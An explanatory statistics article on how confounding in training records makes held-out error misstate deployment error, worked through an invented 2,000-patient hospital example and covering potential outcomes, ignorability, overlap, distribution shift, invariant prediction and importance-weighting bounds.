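# Prediction error when the training data are confounded and the deployment population is not

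## How confounding separates training error from deployment error

Confounding is a distortion that arises when a third factor, the confounder, influences two things and makes them go together although neither causes the other. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of carrying a cigarette lighter, which goes with a higher risk of stroke but doesn't cause it. Smoking is the confounder, because smokers carry lighters and smoking raises the risk of stroke.

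Confounding is best known for distorting estimates of cause and effect, but it also distorts estimates of prediction error. A developer who trains a model on past records usually sets some of them aside, measures the model's error on those, and expects roughly the same error in use. That is reasonable as long as the people in the records (the training population) resemble the people on whom the model will be used (the deployment population). It is no longer reasonable when a confounder determined who got which treatment in the records but doesn't in deployment, for example because a new policy gives everyone the treatment or a trial assigns it at random.

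In medicine, the confounder is often the severity of the illness. The reason a doctor prescribes a drug also affects how the patient fares, which epidemiologists call confounding by indication. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* lists disease severity among the factors that routine health records often capture incompletely.

### A hospital with 2,000 records

Suppose a hospital has records on 2,000 patients, half with severe cases and half with mild ones. Its doctors gave a treatment to 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones. The treatment raises the recovery rate from 5% to 10% among severe patients and from 45% to 50% among mild patients. These figures are invented, and they are treated as exact in the table, so the results include no random variation.

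| Patients | Treated | Recovered, of the treated | Untreated | Recovered, of the untreated | Would recover if all received treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (1,000) | 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 5 (5%) | 100 (10%) |
| Mild (1,000) | 100 | 50 (50%) | 900 | 405 (45%) | 500 (50%) |
| All (2,000) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 1,000 | 410 (41%) | 600 (30%) |

The treatment adds five percentage points to the recovery rate among both severe and mild cases. Yet only 14% of all treated patients recovered, against 41% of untreated patients, so the treatment looks 27 points worse than doing nothing. The totals mislead because nine in ten treated patients were severe cases, while nine in ten untreated patients were mild ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with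 champagne. Life expectancy rises with champagne consumption overall, but falls with it among people of the same income.

Now suppose the hospital treats everyone, and the mix of patients stays the same. The recovery rate will then be 30%, more than twice the rate among the treated patients in the records.

### Potential outcomes and two kinds of risk

Both 14% and 30% are recovery rates under treatment, so we need notation to distinguish them. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The doctor's decision does not change either one. T is 1 if the patient received the treatment and 0 if not. We assume that the recorded outcome Y is Y(1) when T = 1 and Y(0) when T = 0, which is called consistency. The other potential outcome is never observed.

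The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) has a made-up table of 20 members of the family of Zeus, showing whether each would die with a heart transplant and whether each would die without one. Ten would die if everyone had the transplant, and ten would die if no one did, so its average effect is zero. The transplant would still kill six people who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die. Real data would show only one of the two outcomes for each person, so nobody could count those twelve.

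Let f be a model that predicts the outcome under treatment from the recorded variables X, and let L be the loss, a number for how bad a prediction is. For yes-or-no predictions L can simply be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average is then the error rate. With E for an average and a vertical bar for "among those with", the two risks are:

training risk = E[ L(f(X), Y(1)) | T = 1 ]

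deployment risk = E[ L(f(X), Y(1)) ]

The first average is over the patients who received the treatment in the training population. The second is over everyone, because everyone receives the treatment in deployment. The formulas differ only in the condition T = 1, but the hospital can directly estimate only the first, since its records contain Y(1) only for treated patients. *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (Johansson, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) points out that, unless treatment was random, the training risk is in general a biased estimate of the deployment risk, and that the model with the lowest training risk can differ arbitrarily from the model with the lowest deployment risk.

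The bias appears even with a very crude classifier that predicts no treated patient will recover. It is wrong whenever a treated patient does recover, so its error is 14% in training and 30% in deployment. Overfitting cannot explain the 16-point gap, because nobody fitted the rule to data. Adding severity to the rule would not reduce its error at this hospital, since it would still misclassify 10% of severe patients and about half of mild ones, whichever outcome it predicted for them. The gap therefore comes entirely from using training error to measure deployment error.

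More records do not close the gap between training error and deployment error. With 1,000 treated patients, the usual 95% confidence interval around the measured error runs from about 12% to 16%. With 100,000, it runs from 13.8% to 14.2%. The larger sample reduces sampling error, but the interval still centers on 14%, which is the wrong figure for the deployment population. Holding out a test set does not help either, because nine in ten of its treated patients are also severe cases.

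Training error can also be higher than deployment error. The opposite rule, "a treated patient will recover", has an error of 86% in the records and 70% in deployment.

### The part of the error that nobody observed

Johansson and colleagues divide the deployment risk according to who received the treatment in the training population. Writing L for the loss against Y(1), as before:

deployment risk = P(T = 1) × E[ L | T = 1 ] + P(T = 0) × E[ L | T = 0 ]

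The first product, the share of patients who received the treatment times the training risk, is observable. The second contains the error the model would make on the untreated patients if they had received the treatment, which cannot be computed because no record holds the necessary outcomes. In the invented hospital, however, those outcomes are known. With treatment, 10 of the 100 severe untreated patients and 450 of the 900 mild ones would have recovered, or 460 in 1,000, so the classifier's error on them would be 46%. The deployment risk is therefore 0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × 46% = 7% + 23% = 30%, and more than three quarters of it comes from the second product, which real records could not supply.

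Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016), in *Estimating individual treatment effect*, describe the unobserved loss as the loss in a "topsy-turvy" world that has the same patients, but where doctors tend to prescribe the opposite of what real doctors prescribe. In that world, this hospital would treat 10% of severe patients and 90% of mild patients, and the classifier would misclassify 46% of the treated.

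If we have only the recovery totals and assume nothing about the untreated patients, the error in the second term could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the deployment risk could be anywhere from 7% to 57%. Narrowing that range requires either new data or an assumption that connects the untreated patients to the treated ones.

If the hospital had randomised treatment by tossing a coin for each patient, half of the treated patients would have been severe cases, both terms would have had an error of 30%, and the training risk would have equalled the deployment risk. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Causal Regression*, bound the gap between the two risks using a term that measures how far the data depart from a randomised trial. This term is zero when the data come from such a trial.

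Real data show similar gaps, though the true deployment risk is unknown. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, studied a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk using data on 4,149 eligible people from a US cohort. They wanted to estimate its error in a population where nobody starts taking statins, but some people in the cohort had started. The mean squared error against observed outcomes, regardless of statin use, was 0.069. Three methods of correcting for statin use gave 0.086, 0.090 and 0.109. These estimates should agree if the auxiliary models behind them are right, so at least one of those models was probably wrong. Even so, all three estimates were well above the uncorrected figure.

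In a simulation where they knew the true errors, Boyer and colleagues compared an ordinary regression with one fitted specifically to predict outcomes without treatment. The ordinary model had the lower uncorrected test error, 2.9 against 5.5, but the higher true error in an untreated population, 3.6 against 1.0. A developer who relied on the test set would therefore have picked the wrong model.

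### When the treated can stand in for everyone

Three definitions describe when the treated patients carry enough information about the rest. The propensity is the probability of receiving the treatment, given the recorded variables:

e(x) = P(T = 1 | X = x)

In the hospital, the propensity score is 0.9 for a severe patient and 0.1 for a mild one. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) showed in *The Central Role of the Propensity Score in Observational Studies* that adjusting for this score alone removes the bias due to the observed variables, however many there are.

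Whether the observed variables are the right ones is a matter of ignorability, the assumption that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes once the recorded variables are given:

(Y(0), Y(1)) ⫫ T | X

Informally, the assumption is that among patients with the same records, the choice of whom to treat was unrelated to how they would fare. This holds in the hospital if the records include severity. The 100 treated mild patients recovered at a rate of 50%, and the 900 untreated mild patients would have recovered at the same rate if treated. If the records omit severity, it becomes a hidden confounder and the assumption fails. The treated patients recovered at a rate of 14%, the untreated would have recovered at 46% if treated, and no recorded variable accounts for the difference.

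We cannot tell from the records alone whether ignorability holds, because a direct check would require the missing 46%. Shalit and colleagues say its validity has to be judged from domain knowledge. For the hospital, that means asking the doctors what they looked at when they chose whom to treat, and checking whether the records include it.

The remaining condition is overlap. Every kind of patient must have had some chance of each treatment:

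0 < P(T = 1 | X = x) < 1 for every x

The hospital meets the overlap condition, though only 100 mild patients were treated. If the doctors had treated no mild patients, the records would show a single recovery rate under treatment, 10%, and not the 50% rate among mild patients. Any prediction for mild patients would then rest on the form of the model instead of on data, which *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) calls pure extrapolation. Analysts can look for evidence of overlap in the data, which they can't do for ignorability, but Johansson and colleagues warn that overlap becomes harder both to satisfy and to check as the number of recorded variables grows.

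If ignorability and overlap both hold, the 10% and the 50% are correct for their groups, and only the proportions are wrong. Averaging the two figures using the deployment proportions, or equivalently upweighting the treated mild patients, gives the correct answer: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%.

### Beyond medical records

In a recommender system, the treatment is the item displayed and the outcome is the click. Merkov and colleagues, who work at the advertising company Criteo, argue that ordinary engineering creates hidden confounding even though the operator's log contains everything that led to each recommendation. In their main example, a team personalises recommendations with two user features, decides that the second is not worth maintaining, and retrains without it on the previous day's log. The second feature becomes a hidden confounder because it influenced both what users saw and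 what they clicked that day. In a simulation with 400,000 samples, the click rate fell when the retrained model went live and recovered a day later, once the log came from a system that ignored the feature. When two versions of the system ran side by side and trained on a common log, the drop lasted as long as the comparison did. Systems that learn from ratings have a related problem, since whether people rate an item often depends on how much they like it. Averaging over only the observed ratings can therefore misstate the prediction error by a large amount, according to *PUID* (2026).

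In image datasets, an attribute of the image plays the role of the treatment. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays pooled from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the US National Institutes of Health. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The model scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The hospital system was a confounder because it affected both how an image looked and how likely it was to be labeled pneumonia. The share of images with that label was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the images by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

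The same team then deliberately varied the confounding. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai sample and 0.1% of the other had pneumonia, the network scored 0.899 on the pooled test images and 0.641 in Indiana. When the rate was 5% in both samples, it scored 0.739 on the pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap nearly disappeared when the link between hospital and disease was removed. Gathering images from hospitals in one region does not always prevent such a gap. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models trained on such a set did well on held-out images from that set but poorly on images from elsewhere.

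Human preference data are confounded when the same person writes the question and judges the answers. Developers use these judgements to train reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer and are then used to train a chatbot. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also like detailed, technical answers. Their expertise affects both the texts and the judgements. To measure the effect of confounding, the researchers used a dataset in which some people had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, each group with its own type of prompt. They added synthetic labels for the crossed cases, where one group's aim is paired with the other group's type of prompt. When each aim always appeared with the same type of prompt in training, all three of their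 reward models fell to just below 55% accuracy on the crossed cases, where guessing would give 50%. Such training data contain no crossed cases, so overlap fails too. Accuracy rose as the researchers added crossed cases to the training data.

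## Deciding which part of the distribution changes

The first step in estimating deployment error is to write the joint distribution of the variables as a product and mark the factor that deployment changes. For the hospital, let S be severity, T treatment and Y recovery. A causal graph draws each influence of one variable on another as an arrow, here S → T, S → Y and T → Y. Each variable then supplies one factor, its probability given the variables whose arrows point to it:

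P(S, T, Y) = P(S) × P(T | S) × P(Y | S, T)

P(S) is the mix of severe and mild patients, P(T | S) is the doctors' treatment policy, and P(Y | S, T) contains the four recovery rates. If the hospital decides to treat everyone, only the policy changes.

Writing the product as P(T) × P(S | T) × P(Y | S, T) is equally valid mathematically, but the new policy would then change two factors, since the share of severe cases among treated patients would fall from 90% to 50%. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that each factor in the causal order corresponds to an independent mechanism, so researchers can study a shift in one mechanism at a time. The analyst cannot tell from the records which mechanism will change, and has to know what the hospital plans to do differently.

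### When the records contain the confounder

Let D mark whether a patient belongs to the training or the deployment population. The hospital's new policy affects treatment directly and nothing else, so D has a single arrow:

D → T ← S → Y, with T → Y

P_train(Y | S, T) = P_deploy(Y | S, T)

The four recovery rates are the same in both populations. Once severity is an input to the model, only the mix of inputs changes, which is covariate shift.

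*Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) gives a way to check this on the graph. The inputs must block every path from D to Y. Comparing patients with the same treatment blocks the path D → T → Y, but it opens the path D → T ← S → Y by creating a link between D and S. This link arises because most treated patients were severe under the old policy and only half are under the new one. Comparing patients who also have the same severity blocks this second path.

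### When the confounder is hidden

Now delete the severity column. The graph is the same, but S is hidden, and the model can only use the recovery rate given treatment:

P(Y | T) = P(Y | T, severe) × P(severe | T) + P(Y | T, mild) × P(mild | T)

Among treated patients, 90% are severe cases in training and 50% in deployment, so the formula again gives 14% and 30%. The distribution of the outcome given the inputs has changed, which is called concept shift, although the treatment works exactly as before. The only difference from the previous case is that the severity column is missing. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2025) gives the general version of the formula, which averages over the hidden confounder's distribution given the inputs.

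Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts heart disease from obesity. It may do well in the general population and badly in a rehabilitation center full of recent smokers, who are often underweight and have a high risk of heart disease. If the records included smoking, and nothing else differed between the two populations, the problem would be covariate shift.

A confounder can be hidden from a language model even when the text contains it. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) distinguish facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, from facts that a reader could find in the text but that the model's numerical representation has lost. Standard corrections use only the representation, so they assume that nothing outside it differs systematically between the training and deployment populations.

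### When the label goes with an irrelevant attribute

In the third case, a model predicts a label Y from an input X, such as an image, which also reflects an attribute V that has no bearing on the label. A confounder C links the two:

V ← C → Y, with Y → X ← V

In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, C is the hospital system, Y is pneumonia and V is whatever makes one system's images look different from the other's. Leaving out C, the product is

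P(Y, V, X) = P(Y) × P(V | Y) × P(X | Y, V)

and deployment changes the middle factor. Pneumonia looks the same on a given scanner as it did before, but the scanner no longer goes with the disease.

*Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) contrasts this graph with one in which V causes Y. Age, for example, can change how an X-ray looks and also raise the risk of disease. The link between age and disease then still holds when the age distribution changes, so it makes sense to use it for prediction.

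A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much error the third case can produce. Shape determines the label, and colour agrees with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. As p increased from 0.5 to 0.98, an ordinary classifier's training accuracy rose towards 99%, while its test accuracy fell to 14%. A classifier that used only shape stayed near 85% in both training and test.

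This test reverses the link between colour and label, which is harsher than removing it. At p = 0.98, the figures imply that the ordinary classifier was right on almost all images whose colour agreed with the label and on about 12% of the others. If colour were unrelated to the label, colour would agree with the label in half the images, and the classifier's accuracy would be about 56%.

With a single training set, developers may see no sign that colour is unreliable. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses coloured digits from two sources, one with 90% agreement between colour and label and one with 80%. It also uses a selection diagram, a causal graph that marks which mechanisms may differ between sources. Comparing the sources shows that the link between colour and label is unstable, but not how much it will change in deployment.

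### Changing the policy or changing the patients

Removing a confounder's influence on treatment is different from changing how common the confounder is. Suppose the doctors keep their policy, but only 20% of patients are now severe cases. Of every 1,000 patients, they treat 180 severe ones, of whom 18 recover, and 80 mild ones, of whom 40 recover. The recovery rate among the treated is 58 in 260, or 22%. This changes P(S) but not P(T | S), so the confounding is still present, and severe cases make up 69% of the treated despite being only 20% of patients. If the hospital treated everyone, the recovery rate would be 30% with the original mix of patients and 42% with the new one.

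Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, draw a related distinction between interventions on the inputs. An intervention is confounding-removing if it makes the inputs independent of the hidden confounder, as when a coin toss sets them. It is confounding-preserving if the confounder still affects the inputs as it did before, as when every patient receives 5 mg more than the dose the doctor chose.

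Sometimes neither the policy nor the mix changes much. *Feature salience* argues that if a confounder affects both a biomarker and a disease through stable biology, the association between them may carry over to other groups of patients. A model can then use that association safely, even though the biomarker does not cause the disease.

### Naming the deployment population

The same model has different deployment risks if everyone is treated, if a coin toss decides who is treated, or if a new selective policy is adopted. Suppose a model predicts each patient's chance of recovery under whichever treatment the patient gets. One version ignores severity and predicts the rates in the records, 14% with treatment and 41% without. Another uses severity and predicts all four recovery rates correctly. The table gives their mean squared error, counting recovery as 1 and no recovery as 0.

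| Who gets the treatment | Error without severity | Error with severity |
|---|---|---|
| As in the records | 0.181 | 0.167 |
| Everyone | 0.236 | 0.170 |
| A random half | 0.224 | 0.159 |
| Mild cases only | 0.278 | 0.149 |

Treating only mild cases gives the highest error for the first model and the lowest for the second. The second model's error varies even though its probabilities are always right, because some outcomes are harder to predict. A treated mild patient has an even chance of recovery, while an untreated severe patient almost never recovers. Deployment error therefore has no definite value until the developer specifies the treatment policy. It also depends on which patients are included. Among treated patients alone, assigning treatment by coin toss gives the same error as treating everyone, because the coin toss selects a representative half of the patients.

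### Invariant or environment-specific prediction

Many methods try to avoid forecasting the shift by using only invariant relationships, meaning those that hold in every population. The usual argument is that causal effects persist when circumstances change, while associations due to confounding may not. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) give the example of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure in any hospital. These drugs are also associated with higher mortality because doctors give them to severely ill patients, and that association can shift with treatment policy.

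Christiansen and colleagues prove a version of the argument. In their model, Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and ξ is noise that may depend on a hidden confounder. The mean squared error of any predictor g is

E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2E[ξ(f(X) − g(X))]

If g is the causal function f, the first and last terms are zero, so its error is E[ξ²] under every intervention on X. Under an intervention that removes confounding, the last term is zero for every g, so no predictor can have an error below E[ξ²]. The causal function therefore has the lowest worst-case error if at least one of the possible interventions removes confounding. If they all preserve confounding, another predictor can generally achieve a lower worst-case error.

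However, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that ordinary training on pooled data, when carefully implemented, matched the best specialised methods across seven benchmark datasets. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared sets of variables on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task they chose variables that almost certainly influence the outcome, then a wider set that arguably do. For diabetes, for example, they classed education as causal and current smoking as arguably causal, since a diagnosis may also lead people to quit.

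Models with all variables had the best accuracy, within error bars, in both familiar and new populations on all 16 tasks. On seven tasks, the models with only causal variables did little more than predict the more common outcome. Adding variables that the outcome itself affects, such as high blood pressure for diabetes, improved accuracy in new populations on all five tasks that had them. Random subsets of variables were more accurate than the full set only on a task about students' answers, and the better subsets there left out the skill tested, which is clearly a cause. Nastl and Hardt say their results don't contradict the theory, which concerns the worst case over arbitrarily large interventions and assumes that the data include all direct causes. In their simulations, causal variables gave better accuracy only when the shift was strong.

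*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes such results to hidden confounders. In the paper's setting, the distribution of a hidden confounder U differs between environments, such as US states, while P(X, Y | U) stays the same. The paper concludes that models should learn relationships specific to each environment.

A regression on synthetic data illustrates this. X is 0.3U plus noise and Y is X − 2U plus noise, so raising X by one raises Y by one. The average of U is −2 in one training environment and 2 in the other, so average X rises from −0.6 to 0.6 while average Y falls from 3.4 to −3.4. In an example of such a shift, regression on pooled data gave a negative slope, although Y rose with X within each environment, which is another case of Simpson's paradox. Three methods designed for shifts behaved similarly: invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks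 for features with the same best classifier everywhere; VREX, which penalises differences in error between environments; and Group DRO, which minimises error in the worst environment. Adding summaries of X for each environment, such as its mean, recovered the positive slope because they carry information about U, and adding a recorded stand-in for U helped more.

The negative slope is still useful for prediction as long as the confounding persists. The test environments have average U of 0 and 4, and the line through the two training averages also passes through the test averages. The causal slope alone would predict an average Y of 1.2 in the second test environment, where the true average is −6.8.

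Reddy and colleagues' theory uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With φ for the features a model extracts from X, E for the environment and Ŷ for the prediction, they show that

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − ½ I(φ; E | Y) + ½ I(Y; E) + ½ I(φ; E) − ½ I(Y; E | φ) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ)

The first term is the information the features carry about the outcome within an environment, and the last is the part of the features' information the prediction fails to use. The four terms in between measure how features and outcomes vary across environments. Under a second proposition, these four terms cancel if U affects both X and Y and the causal arrows between X and Y all run the same way. A model should then maximise the information within environments and leave as little of it unused as possible.

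The first formula always holds, but the second proposition does not. Suppose the severe patients in the hospital's 2,000 records came from one hospital and the mild ones from another, and treatment is the only input. In the pooled records, treatment carries 0.068 bits of information about recovery. Within each hospital it carries about 0.001 bits on average, because it changes the recovery rate by only five percentage points. The proposition implies that these two numbers are equal. Its proof uses two inequalities that can both hold only when the four terms already cancel, which the causal graph doesn't guarantee.

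The results on real tabular data are more informative. With randomly chosen settings, XGBoost, an ordinary method based on decision trees, averaged 77.0% accuracy in new environments, compared with 73.3% for an ordinary neural network, 72.3% for Group DRO, 64.9% for IRM and 63.1% for VREX. After tuning on five datasets, the neural network reached 80.9%, Group DRO 79.6% and IRM 65.5%. XGBoost's accuracy rose from 69.9% with causal variables to 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all variables. The neural network, Group DRO and VREX were slightly less accurate with all variables than with the arguably causal ones.

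It is less clear that hidden confounders explain these results. Reddy and colleagues found shifts in the inputs, the outcomes and the relationship between them in all eight datasets they measured. A hidden confounder would produce that pattern, but so would a change in the population combined with, say, new eligibility rules for food stamps. Seven of their eight estimates of concept shift are also around 2, which is impossible because a yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit of information. Their measure has a further problem, which they acknowledge. A classifier that is always wrong has zero accuracy but maximal mutual information with the outcome. This matters when deployment reverses an association, as in the coloured-image simulation.

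The hospital example shows when each approach works. If the records omit severity, the pooled model predicts recovery rates of 14% with treatment and 41% without. The causal model predicts 30% and 25%, the rates if everyone or no one received treatment. Their mean squared errors are:

| Deployment population | Pooled model | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy, half severe | 0.181 | 0.207 |
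| Old policy, 20% severe | 0.230 | 0.255 |
| Random half treated | 0.224 | 0.199 |
| Everyone treated | 0.236 | 0.210 |

The pooled model is better as long as the doctors keep their policy, even if the mix of patients changes. The causal model is better once severity no longer determines treatment, but the hospital could not calculate that model's 30% and 25% from records that omit severity. It would need other data or further assumptions.

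Many populations in the tabular benchmarks differ by region or demographic group, and no one intervened to break the link between a confounder and the inputs, so those comparisons resemble the first two rows more than the last two. Environment-specific models can fail badly in the last row. Suppose a model trained on many hospitals under the old policy has learned that a high share of treated patients indicates many severe cases. If a hospital then treats everyone, the model will predict a recovery rate of about 10%, when the true rate is 30%.

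Anchor regression, which Londschien and colleagues use, balances ordinary squared error against a penalty for differences in a model's average error between environments. The analyst chooses the size of the penalty. They used this method and a version based on decision trees to predict events such as circulatory failure in 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases. The penalty improved predictions in new databases, most of all in those least like the training data. For the main experiments, they held out the three databases they expected to differ most, including one from a children's hospital in China.

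A compromise like this still depends on how far the analyst expects deployment to differ from training. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if deployment stays within a chosen set of interventions, the predictor with the lowest worst-case error over that set has a worst-case error no higher than that of the causal function. The predictor can do worse than the causal function if deployment falls outside the set.

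## Reweighting the records to resemble the deployment population

If the records include severity, the hospital can estimate its deployment error from the patients it has already treated. Mild cases make up 10% of those patients but 50% of the patients it is going to treat, so each treated mild patient should count five times. Severe cases will go from 90% to 50%, so each should count 5/9 of a time, or about 0.56. Statisticians call these multipliers importance weights. The crude rule that no treated patient will recover was wrong about 90 severe patients and 50 mild ones, so its weighted error is

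(90 × 5/9 + 50 × 5) / 1,000 = (50 + 250) / 1,000 = 30%

This is the true deployment error, and every number in the calculation comes from the records.

### Why the weighted error equals the deployment error

An importance weight is a group's share of the deployment population divided by its share of the treated patients in the records. When everyone receives the treatment and the mix of patients stays the same, Bayes' rule gives the weight a simple form:

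w(x) = P(x) / P(x | T = 1) = P(T = 1) / P(T = 1 | x)

The last denominator is the propensity, which is why the method is also called inverse-propensity weighting. Half of the hospital's patients received the treatment, so the weights are 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for severe cases and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for mild ones.

The proof is short. With L for the loss against Y(1), and sums over every kind of patient x,

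E[ w(X) L | T = 1 ]
= Σ P(x | T = 1) × w(x) × E[ L | x, T = 1 ]
= Σ P(x) × E[ L | x, T = 1 ]
= Σ P(x) × E[ L | x ]
= deployment risk

The weight cancels P(x | T = 1) in the second sum. This requires overlap, because if the doctors never treated some kind of patient, the weight's denominator would be zero for that kind. Ignorability justifies the next step, since it implies that treated patients of a given kind have the same average loss as all patients of that kind. If the records omit severity, the hospital can only calculate a propensity of 50% for everyone. Every weight is then 1, and the error stays at 14%.

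The weights depend on severity, but the model being tested doesn't have to use it. Boyer and colleagues note that developers can record many variables to correct for confounding and still deploy a model that uses only the few that are easy to obtain. In their simulation where the ordinary test error was lower for the wrong model, the weighted test error matched the true error of both models on average.

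If the mix of patients will also change, the new mix replaces P(x) in the numerator. With 20% severe cases in deployment, the weights are 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 for severe cases and 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 for the rest. The weighted error is 42%, which is again correct.

### What the weights cost in precision

The weighted error is less precise than an ordinary average over 1,000 patients, because 250 of its 300 weighted errors come from 50 people. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) describes the usual measure of this loss. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws from the deployment population that would give an estimate with the same variance. Its exact value is hard to derive, so practitioners generally use an approximation:

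effective sample size ≈ (Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.31 + 100 × 25) = 360

The 1,000 treated patients are therefore worth about 360 patients from the deployment population.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) argues that the derivation of this formula involves so many assumptions that it is hard to call the result even a reasonable approximation. The hospital example supports this criticism. If the treated patients are a random sample, the weighted error of the crude rule has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, about the same as a random sample of 177 deployment patients would give. The formula overstates the effective sample size by a factor of two because it uses only the weights, and this rule makes most of its mistakes on mild patients, who have large weights.

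Reweighting reduces the effective sample size much more when overlap is limited. Suppose the doctors had treated 99% of severe patients and 1% of mild ones. The 1,000 treated patients would then include only 10 mild cases, each with a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40. Whether one mild patient recovered would change the estimated error by five percentage points.

In a smaller sample, the formula can fail to reveal the problem. At that hospital, 37% of samples of 100 treated patients would contain no mild case. All the weights in such a sample are equal, so the formula gives an effective sample size of 100, but the weighted average is only the error among severe patients, about 10%.

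### A bound for a finite sample

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, worked out how far the weighted error can fall below the deployment error. The answer depends mainly on the average squared weight in the training population, or second moment. They express it through a Rényi divergence, one of a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. The second-order version is

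D₂ = log₂ Σ P_deploy(x)² / P_train(x)

and the second moment is 2 to the power D₂. In the hospital it is 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 25 = 2.78. Subtracting 1 gives the variance of the weights, 1.78, which is also the chi-squared divergence between the two populations.

Take a single model, chosen before anyone looks at the n records, with a loss between 0 and 1 and weights no larger than M. With probability at least 1 − δ,

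deployment risk ≤ weighted error + 2M ln(1/δ) / (3n) + √( 2 E[w²] ln(1/δ) / n )

For the hospital, M is 5, n is 1,000 and δ is 0.05, so ln(1/δ) is 3.0. The two added terms are 0.01 and 0.13, which give a margin of about 0.14. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the error in deployment will be at most 44%. If it had 1,000 patients from the deployment population, all the weights would be 1 and the margin would be 0.08. If the treatment rates in its records were 99% and 1%, the margin would be 0.49, which is too wide to be much use.

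An ordinary confidence interval would be narrower, about seven points either way, but it relies on a normal approximation and an estimate of the variance. The bound holds at any sample size and for any loss between 0 and 1. It also holds if the hospital uses the same records to pick the best of 1,000 candidate models, but ln(1,000) is then added to ln(1/δ) in both terms, and the margin grows to 0.27.

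Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that the dependence on the second moment is real. If the candidates include a model that is always wrong, then under a mild condition there is a fixed positive probability that some candidate's weighted error misses its true error by at least

√( (E[w²] − 1) / (4n) )

For the hospital this is 0.02. The guaranteed probability is well under 1%, so this result implies little about a typical sample, but the always-wrong model illustrates the reason for it. That model's true error is 100%, while its weighted error is the average weight, and the average of the hospital's 1,000 weights varies by about four percentage points from sample to sample.

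### Weights with no upper limit

Severity has only two levels here, so no weight exceeds 5. With a continuous variable, the weights often have no maximum. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, gives the example of two normal distributions with the same spread and means of 0 and 0.05. The distributions are almost indistinguishable, yet the weight grows without limit towards one end. Values extreme enough to get very large weights hardly ever occur in either population, and the second moment of the weights is only 1.0025.

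For this situation, Cortes and colleagues give a second upper bound that requires only a finite second moment. It covers a whole class of models at once, but apart from logarithmic factors its margin shrinks as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving the margin takes more than six times as many records instead of four. The bound is also loose, since with the hospital's second moment and 1,000 records, the margin is 0.78 even for a very simple class of models.

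When the second moment is infinite, learning can fail outright. Cortes and colleagues showed this with points in a plane, labelled positive inside a circle of radius 1 and negative outside it. The training points and the deployment points each came from two bell-shaped clusters. One cluster was centred on the circle in both cases, and the other lay to one side of it in training and above it in deployment. The candidate classifiers were straight lines touching the circle.

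When the training clusters had 0.75 times the standard deviation of the deployment clusters, weighted learning quickly found a good line. When the ratio was 0.3, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points and varied widely across the 40 runs. The weights have a finite second moment only if the ratio exceeds about 0.71, so the first experiment met this condition and the second did not.

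In a more extreme case, both populations are normal with mean 0, and the standard deviation is 1 in training and 10 in deployment. The training points cover the middle of the deployment population, but the most extreme of n points has a weight of order n^0.99, while all n weights together should add up to about n. So a few points at the edge of the sample determine which model is selected.

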